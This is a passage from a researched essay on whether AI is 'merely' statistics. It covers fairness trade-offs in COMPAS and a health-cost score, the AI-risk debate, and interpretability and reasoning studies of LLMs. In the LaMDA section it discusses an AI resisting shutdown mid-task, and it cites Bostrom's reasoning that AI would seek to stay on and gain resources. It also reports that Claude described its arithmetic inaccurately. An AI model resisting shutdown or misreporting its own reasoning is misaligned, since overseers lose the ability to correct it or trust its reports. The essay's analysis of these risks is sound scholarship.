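2. Those 350 are 70 percent of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in all.
3. The other 150 flagged people do not reoffend. Since 500 people in the group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 150 in 500, or 30 percent.
4. In group B, 300 people reoffend and the score flags 210, who are 70 percent of 300 flagged people. The remaining 90 are false positives among 700 people who do not reoffend, or about 13 percent.

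An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to get a flag, although a flag means exactly the same thing in both groups. Chouldechova expressed the relationship as a formula. Here p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first bracket is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. The second is the number of wrong flags for each correct one. The last term is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. For group A this gives 1 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 0.30, and for group B 0.429 × 0.429 × 0.7 = 0.129. Only the first factor differs between the groups, and it depends on how many people in each group reoffend, which the designer of the score does not control.

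In Broward County the base rates were 51 and 39 percent. Because these differed while the precision was nearly equal, the two groups could not have had both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Chouldechova still found large differences in the error rates when only scores above 7 counted as high risk, the cut-off some critics thought ProPublica should have used.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result for scores that give a probability. They set three conditions:

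- The probabilities are accurate within each group, so that about 20 percent of the people with a score of 20 percent reoffend.
- People who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting all three only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates and an LLM's estimates as much as to a regression. A more capable model avoids the conflict only to the extent that it approaches perfect prediction.

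Northpointe and ProPublica had measured different kinds of fairness. Corbett-Davies and co-authors (2016) wrote in The Washington Post that "a subtle ethical question" was central to the dispute. More data from Broward County would have improved the estimates in all four rows of the table, but could not have shown which row a court should care about most.

### The price of each kind of equality

A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. Suppose the designer lowers group A's rate to group B's 13 percent and keeps the precision at 70 percent. By the formula, the score would then miss 70 percent of group A's reoffenders, or 350 people instead of 150, while wrongly flagging about 64 people instead of 150. Chouldechova similarly found that matching COMPAS's false positive rates at equal precision would mean missing around 70 percent of the Black defendants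 who were later rearrested.

She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let the precision differ. ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that she reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups. Precision stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants. ProPublica suggested that such a revision need not reduce the ability to predict crime. But if the false positive rate for Black defendants fell to 23 percent, the formula implies that about half of the Black defendants who were arrested again would have been labeled low-risk, up from 28 percent. A judge who knew that the same label meant a 69 percent risk for a Black defendant and 59 percent for a white defendant would also have a reason to treat them differently.

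Whether any of these exchanges is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is, which the formula doesn't include. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. By the same reasoning as for the bank's loans, if a miss is c times as bad as a wrongful flag, the best cut-off is a risk of 1/(1 + c), which is 28 percent for a ratio of 2.6 and about 6 percent for a ratio of 15. An old legal maxim holds that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would put the cut-off at 91 percent. The maxim is about convictions, but a person jailed before trial has also lost their liberty. A county could therefore use the same scores to detain almost everyone or almost nobody, depending on how it weighs the two errors.

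What happens to people with high scores also matters. Chouldechova points out that the US federal courts have a risk score meant to support efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score there may bring help instead of a penalty. A false positive may then do little harm, and the person with reason to complain is the one who needed help but got a low score.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

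American health systems use scores in this second way, to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used scores. Race was not an input to the score, so it would have passed Domingos's test. The score used a year of insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The health system automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the programme.

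The cost predictions were accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than white patients with the same scores.

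The explanation is that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including problems with transport, work and childcare that keep poorer patients from seeing a doctor, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes. Whatever the reasons, a program that predicts spending accurately will underestimate the needs of people on whom the system spends too little. In a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

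A developer could choose cost as the target without being prejudiced. Insurers record it for everybody, sicker patients cost more on average, and the programme was partly meant to save money. But choosing cost meant deciding that the programme should go to expensive patients rather than ill ones, and a developer could easily make that decision without noticing. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, treats this as a general limitation of quantitative work, which has to measure a stand-in for what people care about.

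Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients, changing only the target. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent when the model predicted cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second model's top group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the first, so a hospital that changed targets would lose some ability to find expensive patients. Whether to accept that loss depends on the purpose of the programme.

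COMPAS has the same problem, because it is meant to predict new offences but the records show arrests. Chouldechova notes that American police were solving only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. If 40 percent of each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in one group and a quarter in the other, the arrest rates are 20 and 10 percent. A score that matches these rates perfectly will rate the first group as twice as dangerous and, like a formula fitted to biased faculty ratings, will pass any check against the records. *Study Indicates Racial Bias Skews Criminality Risk Assessment Tool*, in Criminal Legal News, quotes the political scientist Laurel Eckhouse, who considered this reliance on the justice system's own data a fundamental problem with such tools.

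### Is a formula easier to correct than a judge?

A defender of scoring can accept all of this and reasonably reply that judges and doctors face the same trade-offs, and that their mistakes are harder to find and fix. ProPublica could check thousands of COMPAS scores because the program recorded one for every defendant. Judges leave no record of how likely they thought each defendant was to reoffend, and they can't decide 7,000 old cases again with one factor changed. Chouldechova herself warned against abandoning data-driven scores because of bad headlines.

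The health study supports the reply. Doctors reviewed patients with fairly high scores and could have corrected for the program's failure to account for illness, but there is little sign that they did. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference that could easily be chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 percent. The researchers also took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where one of them worked. A hospital probably could not get a comparable answer about its doctors so quickly.

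But an audit requires access to information about the system. ProPublica depended on Florida's open-records laws, and Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to a commercial program's inputs, predictions and target. Defendants who wanted to challenge their COMPAS scores could not see the calculation. Fixing a problem also requires someone to act on the audit's findings, and Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores.

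Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, reject the comparison of software with a single human mind. Employers, lenders and universities rarely let one person decide alone. They have written rules, stated reasons and chances to appeal because people are biased and their reasoning is hard to inspect, and software can remove these protections. One system for assessing whether people qualified for a carer used a form that asked about foot problems, and the assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. An audit of average accuracy could easily miss such a case, but a human reviewer allowed to depart from the form would probably catch it.

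The reply therefore supports replacing unaided judgement with a well-tested formula, provided outsiders can inspect the formula and the people it affects can contest the result. It does not support limiting that inspection to technical evaluation. An evaluator who compared the health program's predictions with actual costs would have found that they matched about equally well for Black and white patients. The researchers found the fault because they asked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

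Sublime (2024) repeats the warning in *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that developers use good performance figures to justify claims of fairness. Sublime also argues that removing bias from the training data is not enough when the idea behind a system is unsound, as with programs said to detect criminality or sexual orientation from a face. Results broken down by group, the kind of figures that started the COMPAS dispute, are still sometimes missing. The Royal Statistical Society made this complaint about live facial recognition in 2026.

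## The claim enters the debate on AI risk, 2014 to 2022

The debate on AI risk concerned machines that nobody had built yet, whereas COMPAS and the hospital score were already in use when people argued about them. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk warned that advanced AI might threaten humanity's survival, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the reasoning in the book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that a very capable machine could be dangerous without hating anyone. Staying switched on and controlling more resources would help it achieve almost any goal, so pursuing its goal could bring it into conflict with its makers.

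Many replies relied on the capability claim or the agency claim. If AI only fits patterns in data, perhaps it will never be capable enough to be dangerous, or will have no goals to pursue.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known reply in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do productive work on that yet. He saw no way for "the software we write" to turn evil. Others who built AI were more concerned, including Demis Hassabis, who had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling his company, DeepMind, to Google.

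Ng's evidence came from machine translation. Programs had processed nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". The observation was fair in 2015, and LLMs still need far more text than a child does. But a method that learns inefficiently can reach a high standard with enough data and computing power. Machine translation has since improved so much that, as Bender reports, translators have lost much of their work and are offered less money to correct a program's output.

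The Mars comparison also assumes that early work would be useless. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion among people who worried about "unfriendly AI", objected that Ng had picked a problem that would be absurd to work on until several other things had happened. The comparison persuades only people who are nearly certain that very capable machines are a long way off. If it takes 20 years of research to learn how to control such a machine, someone who sees a 10 percent chance that it will arrive within 20 years has a reason to start now, even if they think it will probably take longer.

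Ng did not rule out that computers could be intelligent or creative. His reply was mainly about timing, and most fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in a 2016 poll also expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years. He was also impatient with hype about evil AI because he thought it was covering up a more serious problem, the loss of jobs, as he told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017).

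### What Pearl meant by "curve fitting"

Judea Pearl won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he says in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Pearl was making a precise point about what a given kind of data can show, though the line sounds like a general dismissal of AI.

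One of his examples is a barometer, which falls before a storm. Suppose that over 100 days the barometer reads low on 20 days, and storms follow on 18 of them. Storms also follow on 4 of the other 80 days. A model fitted to these records gives a 90 percent chance of a storm after a low reading, which is a useful forecast. Then suppose someone pushes the needle down by hand every morning. Storms will still come on about 22 days in 100, because moving the needle does not change the weather. If the needle did control the weather, storms would come on about 90 days. The original records would look the same in either case, so no curve fitted to them, however flexible, can show whether the needle controls the weather.

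Pearl described a "ladder of causation" with three levels. The first, observation, covers questions such as how likely a storm is after a low barometer reading. The second, intervention, covers what happens if someone moves the barometer's needle. The third, counterfactuals, covers questions such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the air pressure had been higher. He argued that a machine needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what, to get beyond the first level.

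This is a limited version of the capability claim with a mathematical reason behind it, and Pearl did not extend it to machines in general. He was "very impressed" by how many problems curve fitting had solved. He expected machines with causal models to reach human-level intelligence and to have free will and a capacity for evil. Quoting him to show that AI cannot be dangerous therefore reverses his view.

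LLMs also made Pearl reconsider the limit. In Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he describes giving ChatGPT a puzzle in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. The question is whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT answered that the other shot would have killed the prisoner anyway, which Pearl called an "A+ answer". He had assumed that the training data would be observations of the world, but text also contains people's explanations of causes. He concluded that the ladder's restrictions no longer held for systems trained on text. In *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, Wu and Yu likewise conclude that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, though they think his theory of causation is still valuable.

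In 2023 Pearl still believed that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and could not apply the lesson to a similar problem about inoculations. But he was more worried than before. "I used to feel safe about AI," he told Mackenzie, adding that a far more capable machine might decide to dominate the world. He wondered whether it was a blessing that ChatGPT was "so stupid", since enthusiasm for it might delay more dangerous systems.

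### "Sophisticated counting machines"

*The Case Against the Case Against AI*, an essay published in Quillette in January 2022, draws a conclusion about policy from the method claim. It reviews *The Age of AI*, in which Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher called for government oversight of AI and for international negotiations comparable to those on nuclear weapons. The essayist disagreed, and based the counter-argument on the writer Erik Larson's description of machine learning systems as "sophisticated counting machines".

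According to the essay, a machine that counts past events can only model the past. It is like a turkey that expects food every morning because food has always come, until the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. Such a machine can search combinations of data and rules that people supplied, but it can never "conceive an authentically new science or technology". It also has no will, so the essayist saw no reason to worry about machines with objectives of their own.

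Anyone who learns from experience can make the turkey's mistake, including the farmer. The example shows that predictions based on the past can fail, but it does not show that a machine cannot discover anything. The essayist could class the theorems that AI systems have since proved as improvements to existing mathematics, but the same would then be true of nearly everything human mathematicians do.

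The essay's examples are also good reasons for oversight. The essayist, whose company used similar methods to process claims, accepted that mistakes matter little in advertising but a great deal in autonomous weapons, because "kinetic decisions cannot be undone". The essayist also cited Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who overrode a computer's warning of a nuclear attack. If counting machines fail in unfamiliar situations, governments have a reason to agree on where armies may use them, whether or not the machines have goals.

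Holland Michel (2023) starts from a similar premise but argues for stricter policy in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the research institute Chatham House. The paper argues that AI is "not actually intelligent" and that governments that assume otherwise will overlook its failures. It recommends that governments assess risks before anyone develops a system and be willing to call some uses undesirable.

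### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defended the capability claim much more carefully. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They used "form" for the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. "Meaning" was the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. To understand an expression is to work out that intention. They argued that a system trained only to predict form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, and illustrated this with a story:

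1. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable.
2. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and good at statistics, but it knows no English and cannot observe the islands. Over time it learns to predict B's replies.
3. O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to resemble what B used to write.
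4. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions and asks how well it works. O has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B did after similar messages. A may accept this, but only because A supplies the meaning.
5. A bear attacks A, who has a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O cannot help, and the bear eats A.

Bender and Koller thought that O would not do better after reading more messages, because people constantly have new things to communicate and O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But O might instead work out from the messages how things on the islands behave, for instance that rope bends and bears chase people, and use this to answer a message it has never seen before. The argument depends on whether text contains enough information for that, and researchers have since found evidence that LLMs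 do form some internal models of what their text describes.

Bender and Koller used the story to predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The philosopher John Searle made no such prediction in an older thought experiment. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, and he granted that the answers could be perfect. When Bender and Koller gave the request about the bear to GPT-2, an early LLM from OpenAI, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice in reply to such requests. A defender of the claim can maintain that the advice means nothing to the chatbot, but then the claim no longer predicts what a chatbot can't do.

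Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained on form alone. In another example, a model is trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, with no information about what any program does when it runs, and must then work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that the code includes tests that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding", some link between the code and what it does. Developers now also train LLMs on images, and post-training adds feedback on their answers. The octopus argument therefore applies better to the first stage of training than to a finished chatbot.

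### "Stochastic Parrots" and what it asked for

The octopus fools A because A assumes that the replies come from someone who means them. That mistake is central to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote while Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper defines a stochastic parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how probable each combination is but "without any reference to meaning".

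This definition combines the method claim with the capability claim, yet the paper uses it to ask for more scrutiny. It lists these harms:

- **Cost:** One estimate put the emissions from training a model with an automated search for the best design at 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. People in places such as the Maldives bear the effects of warming, while companies build few large models for their languages.
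- **Undocumented data:** Text from the internet overrepresents some groups and opinions. Developers who collect more than they can document cannot easily trace a fault to its source.
- **Misdirected research:** A model may pass tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues in them, which draws effort away from other methods.
- **Harmful text:** Models can repeat stereotypes and abuse, and extremists could use them to fill message boards with apparent supporters.
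- **Misplaced trust:** Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".
- **Loss of privacy:** Users can sometimes extract personal details from a model's training data.

Bender and colleagues connect several of these harms to accountability. Readers normally assume that someone takes responsibility for the truth of a text, but a model's output can enter a conversation without anyone doing so. On this view, it is more important to decide which people are responsible for a machine because the machine cannot mean anything.

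"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" urged researchers to consider environmental and financial costs before building a model, and to collect only as much data as they could afford to document. It recommended that teams imagine at the outset that their project has failed, work out why, and consult the people it might affect. It also raised the possibility of marking synthetic text so that others could detect it, and of regulating its use. It called work on synthetic human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development".

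Most of these recommendations would make sense even if LLMs understood every word, because the models would still use electricity and could still reveal someone's address. Bender and colleagues also questioned whether larger models brought the field any closer to machines that understand language. That doubt is less convincing now that models have become far more capable through both greater size and further training.

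Both sides agreed that Google had asked Gebru to withdraw the paper, Fortune (2020) reported. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email printed in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and on reducing bias, and that reviewers had received it a day before the deadline, though they needed two weeks. Gebru wrote to colleagues that she had been ordered to retract it and could hear the criticisms only if her manager read them to her from a confidential document. She set conditions for staying, including that Google name the people consulted. Google treated this as a resignation, while Gebru said the company had fired her.

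According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft had 128 references and mentioned some research on efficiency and bias but described it as insufficient. Dean had a point about efficiency, since the figure of 284 tonnes came from an unusually compute-intensive procedure. But researchers can usually add missing references, and another Google researcher said that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest. In his email, Dean did not object to describing LLMs as systems without understanding, so that description was not among Google's stated reasons, whatever its full motives were.

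### The dispute over LaMDA

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI team, told The Washington Post that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He compared it to a human child (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). According to *LaMDA Comes Alive*, an article from Ng's education company, the chat transcripts included statements that LaMDA was a person and feared being turned off. After Lemoine hired a lawyer for LaMDA and spoke to a member of a congressional committee, Google suspended him for breaking confidentiality and later fired him. A Google spokesperson said there was "no evidence that LaMDA was sentient (and lots of evidence against it)".

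AI researchers broadly agreed that Lemoine was wrong, as Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. The transcripts were weak evidence of sentience, because people have written many stories about machines that fear being switched off, and a model trained on such stories can produce similar lines whether or not it feels anything. For the same reason, a chatbot's denial that it has feelings would prove little.

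Researchers who study AI's present harms saw the episode as an example of what they had warned about. DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), an announcement from the institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, lists an engineer's belief in sentient chatbots among those harms. Tech Newsday's *Experts Reject Google Engineer's Claim That AI Is Sentient* (2022) reports that Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, called the discussion a distraction that took pressure off large technology companies.

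The best argument on this side is that people who believe a machine made a decision may stop asking who chose its data and decided to use it. Bender cites four reasons from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum why responsibility for software is already hard to trace: many people contribute to it, licences deny liability, users accept bugs as normal, and people blame the computer. Treating the computer as a mind makes it easier to blame, although it cannot pay compensation or be dismissed. On this view, "stochastic parrot" is a useful description because it directs attention back to the company behind the system.

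People worried about catastrophe can accept Google's denial that LaMDA was sentient and still think it dangerous to describe LLMs as parrots. Their best argument is that harm depends on what a system does, whatever it feels or understands. For example, a system that has learned to complete tasks could cause harm if it acted to stop someone from switching it off halfway through one. LaMDA only produced text for a person to read, but developers have since given LLMs tools to carry out long tasks on computers. With these tools, a tendency to write about resisting shutdown could become a tendency to resist it. People who think of LLMs as parrots may not prepare for this, and the research needed to prevent it could take years.

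These arguments are compatible. The law can hold an owner responsible for a dog that bites, even though the dog has its own aims, and it could do the same for the maker of an AI system that pursues goals. Neither group accepts the oversight claim. Their deeper disagreement is about priorities. Critics such as Whittaker fear that speculation about future machines lets companies avoid questions about present ones, while people worried about catastrophe fear that a focus on present systems will leave society unprepared for more capable ones.

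Bender's position had broadened by 2026. She still denied that LLMs understand language, and called AI a "parlor trick" because fluent text leads people to imagine a mind behind it. She also described AI as an ideology that moves authority from individuals to centralised institutions. Citing work by Gebru and Émile Torres, she traced the pursuit of human-level AI to movements with roots in eugenics. That history may explain why some people want to build human-level AI, but it isn't evidence of whether they will succeed or whether the result would be dangerous.

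In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered the parrot description with "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", much as Newell and Simon had once argued that people are programmed too. Bender has a better answer to this than the critics of the 1960s had, because she and Koller identified a specific difference between people and LLMs. Small children learn words from people who attend to the same objects as they do, and in one experiment toddlers did not pick up names spoken by someone behind a screen. This is good evidence that LLMs learn language differently from children, but it does not establish what LLMs will be unable to do. Bender's case for holding companies accountable does not depend on establishing that.

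## What research on language models shows about the word "merely", 2022 to 2026

Researchers can test parts of the claim that LLMs are parrots. Between 2022 and 2026, they examined the internals of trained models, gave models puzzles designed to expose shallow tricks, and applied them to unsolved problems. The results contradict the broadest versions of the capability claim and the agency claim, though some narrower doubts remain.

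### "Justa" next-token predictor

Millière and Buckner (2024) named the redescription fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. It is the mistake of arguing that an LLM cannot have some mental ability because it only performs statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only firing neurons. The argument is valid only if the critic adds evidence that such a system is inherently incapable of the ability.

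Some very simple systems can be proved unable to do certain tasks. One example is a program that calculates ax + by + c, where x and y are each 1 if a switch is on and 0 if it is off, and lights a lamp if the total is above zero. No choice of a, b and c makes the lamp light when exactly one switch is on and stay dark otherwise. If each switch alone lights the lamp, then a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, so a + b + 2c > 0. If the lamp is dark with both switches off, then c ≤ 0, so a + b + c is at least as large as a + b + 2c and is also above zero. The lamp therefore lights when both switches are on. A network with a second layer can avoid this limit. Nobody has produced a comparable proof that networks like LLMs cannot understand or reason.

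Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working part-time on AI safety at OpenAI, used the word "justaism" for the habit of dismissing GPT as "justa" next-token predictor or "justa" stochastic parrot. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from February 2024, he complained that people confuse the question of what AI will do, including whether it could take over from humanity, with the question of whether it will ever "truly think". A person can consistently answer yes to either question and no to the other. When a commenter wrote that GPT only seems to interpret and only seems to learn, Aaronson replied that in that case it would only seem to change civilisation.

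Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that evolution selected people for reproducing, so a critic who dismisses LLMs as next-token predictors should also call people "just next-child producers". A simple training objective can evidently produce a complicated system. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that, at the level of description where an AI predicts tokens, a person predicts the next piece of sensory data. These comparisons show that the objective does not rule out thought, but not that LLMs think, since evolution also produced bacteria, which do not think. Hussain and colleagues exempt arguments like Bender and Koller's from their criticism because critics who make them identify what is missing and give a reason.

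A sceptic can accept all this and still hold that a simple description shifts the burden of proof. Millière and Buckner partly agree. They discuss "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which converses perfectly because its builders have stored an answer to everything anyone might say. Most philosophers would not call it intelligent. Because LLMs can memorise a great deal of text, Millière and Buckner propose assuming at first that an LLM only looks up answers, then checking whether evidence refutes this. They think behaviour alone cannot refute it, because a machine like Blockhead could behave the same way.

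People readily saw a mind in a program as simple as ELIZA, which is another reason to demand strong evidence. Hussain and colleagues reply that people have also long underrated the minds of animals, and they ask critics to specify which ability they mean and what would count as having it.

The burden-of-proof argument is reasonable when deciding whether to credit a chatbot with understanding, but it is much weaker when applied to safety. Someone deciding whether to leave an LLM unattended with a company's passwords loses little by overestimating it and may lose a lot by underestimating it, so they have reason to assume it is capable until tests show otherwise.

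### A game board inside a model

An early attempt to rule out mere lookup used Othello, a game in which players place pieces on a 64-square board and turn over their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained separate programs, called probes, on the model's internal numbers, and the probes could identify which squares were empty and which player held the others. When the researchers altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position, so the model was using its internal board to make predictions.

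Later tests made the result less clear. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained models on Othello. The models almost always chose legal moves, and the researchers then trained them further to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The models seemed to have recovered as much of the board as they needed to choose legal moves.

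Two other tests by Vafa and colleagues gave mixed results. A transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) that had learned to predict moves could then learn to say which colour had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from scratch. Its first training had clearly taught it something about the board. But that training did not make it better at treating different sequences of moves alike when they led to the same position. It scored 0.703 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the untrained network scored 0.708.

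Othello is also much simpler than language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to follow the computation in one of the company's commercial LLMs, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", parts that each tend to become active for a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced which for a given text, then tested their account by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

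For a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with that for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before it began the second line, and when the researchers suppressed them, the line ended in "habit" instead. The model produced one token at a time, but it had prepared the end of the line before writing the rest.

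Anthropic's researchers reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also said that the copy omits part of the original's computation and does not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on. The published cases are successes, and Anthropic was studying its own product. Even so, a few well-tested cases are enough to show that "it only predicts the next word" can be true of an LLM's output without describing how the LLM produces it.

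Claude's explanations of how it reached its answers were less reliable. It added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it instead described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

### Orbits without gravity

The best evidence for a limited capability claim comes from planetary orbits. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. The force between a planet and the sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

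Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. The experiment had four steps:

1. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.
2. They gave it some examples of the true forces and trained it further to predict forces.
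3. They used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its answers.
4. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems.

A network that had learned Newton's law would have produced the same formula for every sample, but the five samples produced five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three left out distance. A simple method given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the test was possible to pass.

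Vafa and colleagues also tested three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data presumably included many descriptions of gravity. The LLMs received 450 positions for each of five planets, with the force given for ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of their force predictions for the other positions were poor. This small test mainly shows that knowing a law does not guarantee recognising when to apply it.

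The orbit model did what Pearl meant by curve fitting. But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that its failure depended on how Vafa's group had set it up. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu's group gave their network ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Then they varied how many past positions it could use.

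Newton's method can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose, in suitable units, that the sun is at (0, 0) and a planet has moved from (0.98, −0.20) to (1.00, 0.00). In a straight line, it would next reach (1.02, 0.20), but gravity pulls it 0.04 towards the sun during that interval, so it arrives at (0.98, 0.20). A network that can use 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

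Liu and colleagues measured how well they could read each kind of information from the network's internal numbers, where 1 means perfectly:

| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A network trained only to predict positions can therefore learn to calculate forces. However, the researchers limited it to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law requires no more, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. The network did not write down a law. The version that fitted ellipses predicted more accurately over long periods, so a developer looking for the best predictor would have chosen Kepler's method.

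### Eight disks on three pegs

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many people took as proof that LLMs cannot reason. It tested "reasoning models", LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the moves required while the rules stay the same.

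Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. At 8 disks, which take 255 moves, nearly all its solutions were wrong. Every model tested failed in this way at some puzzle size, and near that size the models began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Including the correct procedure in the instructions did not help.

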